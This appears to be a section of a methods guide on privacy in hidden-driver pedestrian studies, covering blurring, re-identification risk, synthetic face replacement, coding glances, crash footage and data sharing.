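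Even strongly blurred footage may not be safe to publish. *Privacy Blur* (2025) shows that an attacker can approximately reverse ordinary blurring using only the blurred picture. *RoboCap-10k* calls its blur irreversible because the team distributes only the blurred video, but that doesn't prevent this attack. Cropping and sufficiently coarse pixelation don't have this weakness, because they discard the information. A team should cover faces and plates with a solid colour in anything it publishes.

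Covering a person's face in footage leaves their clothes, hair and walk visible. In a test on 50 video clips, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues used software to match people in the first part of each clip with people in the last part.

| What the team did to the people | Matched by appearance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% |
| Replaced the face only | 97.5% |
| Blurred the whole body | 78.7% |
| Replaced the whole person with a synthetic one | 24.5% |
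| Covered the whole body in grey | 6.1% |

Replacing only the face gave no protection against this kind of matching. Matching is easier than naming a stranger, because people wore the same clothes in both parts of the clip. But a student who remembers a friend's red coat and the time of a lecture can recognise the friend in the same way. A team should therefore store face-masked video as securely as the original unless the masking covers the whole body.

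Some recordings are made to allow such matching. *PACT* (2026) examines StreetAware, a set of street-intersection videos whose makers blurred the faces but intended users to track people from frame to frame. A hidden-driver team also has to track each person through its footage to measure how long that person waits.

### Measuring glances when faces are masked

Blurring can remove what the study is trying to measure. In Buettner and colleagues' own recordings, software's estimates of head direction from blurred images typically differed by 5.4 degrees from its estimates from the originals. On PP4AV the difference was 9.9 degrees. That may be accurate enough to tell whether someone turned towards the car, but a display and a driver's seat that appear half a metre apart are separated by only about 3 degrees when seen from 10 metres in front. Head direction also doesn't show where the eyes moved.

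| Method | What the team can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code first, mask afterwards | Everything visible in the original | Coders see people's faces |
| Keep only extracted positions | Waiting time, path, walking speed and distance from the car | No record of glances or expressions |
| Replace faces with synthetic ones | Rough head direction | The software may change the expression or gaze |

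Coding the video before masking faces suits most hidden-driver studies of glances. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), which covers Indian traffic, masked faces only after annotators had finished working with the unblurred images. A hackathon gives many people access to the originals, but a hidden-driver team can manage with two coders on an offline computer. The coders should settle their disagreements before the team deletes the video, because nobody can check a glance afterwards.

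A study of crossing and waiting needs only people's positions, extracted from the footage. The team should store one point per person rather than a moving outline of the body, because software can match people by their walk from outlines alone. In tests by Chen, Thaqi and colleagues, such software matched 83% of people.

Synthetic faces preserve head direction better than blurring does. Buettner and colleagues' version reduced the head-direction error to 3.3 degrees on their own recordings and 4.4 degrees on PP4AV. Recognition software matched 6.2% and 6.4% of these faces to their originals, slightly more than after strong blurring. An older replacement method, which they rebuilt for comparison, preserved head direction even better, but the software could still match 64.9% and 78.5% of the faces it produced to the originals.

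Other methods are meant to preserve finer detail, such as gaze direction (*HYDRO*, 2026) or expression (Egin, Tangherloni and Dantcheva, *Now You See Me, Now You Don't*, 2026). *Chehre* (2026) transferred the facial movements in 2,400 recordings to synthetic faces, and the original and transferred movements had an average similarity of 0.958, where 1 is a perfect match. But these methods were developed for clear views of faces, not for pedestrians several metres from a car. Buettner and colleagues left heads smaller than 24 pixels blurred instead of replacing them.

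Synthetic faces are better for illustrating results than for producing them, because the software may have added the fear that a coder sees on a generated face. A team that still wants to code such video should first code 50 encounters with the original faces and again with the synthetic ones, and publish the differences.

### If the cameras record a crash or a crime

After a crash, the team should first help anyone who is hurt and call the emergency services. They should then stop the cameras from overwriting the video and save the original from every camera, without masking or trimming it. The normal deletion date no longer applies to the crash footage but still applies to the rest of the day's footage.

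The hidden driver may be legally responsible for the crash, so neither the driver nor the study's leader should control the evidence. The university's legal office or data protection officer can keep the clip and record who copies it. The team must also report the crash to the insurer and the ethics board, and tell the police about the hidden driver even if this ends the study.

If the police ask for footage, the team should check what legal power the police are using and hand over only the relevant part. If the team notices what looks like a serious crime, the EDPB's guidelines allow it to approach the police when it has a reasonable suspicion and a legal ground for sharing the video. Coders shouldn't search the footage for minor offences, such as cycling on the pavement, because the team didn't film people for that purpose.

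### Showing and sharing the footage

At Stanford, Rothenbücher and colleagues also applied their consent rule for published images to images shown in research meetings. This was sensible, because visitors or sponsors who see a clip may know the person in it. But the rule still allowed the researchers to study footage of people who had not agreed to be shown.

A team that adopts this rule should ask for permission after revealing the hidden driver, because someone who agrees earlier may not realise that the clip shows them being fooled. The form should have separate boxes for research meetings, scientific publications and the press, and should warn that the team can't recall a printed article. If two friends appear in a picture and only one agrees, the team has to obscure the other person or choose a different picture.

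Other researchers rarely need the video to check the statistics. The team can give them a table with the condition, waiting time, glance time and group size for each encounter. The table can leave out exact times of day, which could help someone identify a friend. To show how the car and the pedestrians moved, the team can publish a drawing of their paths or film a re-enactment with its own staff.
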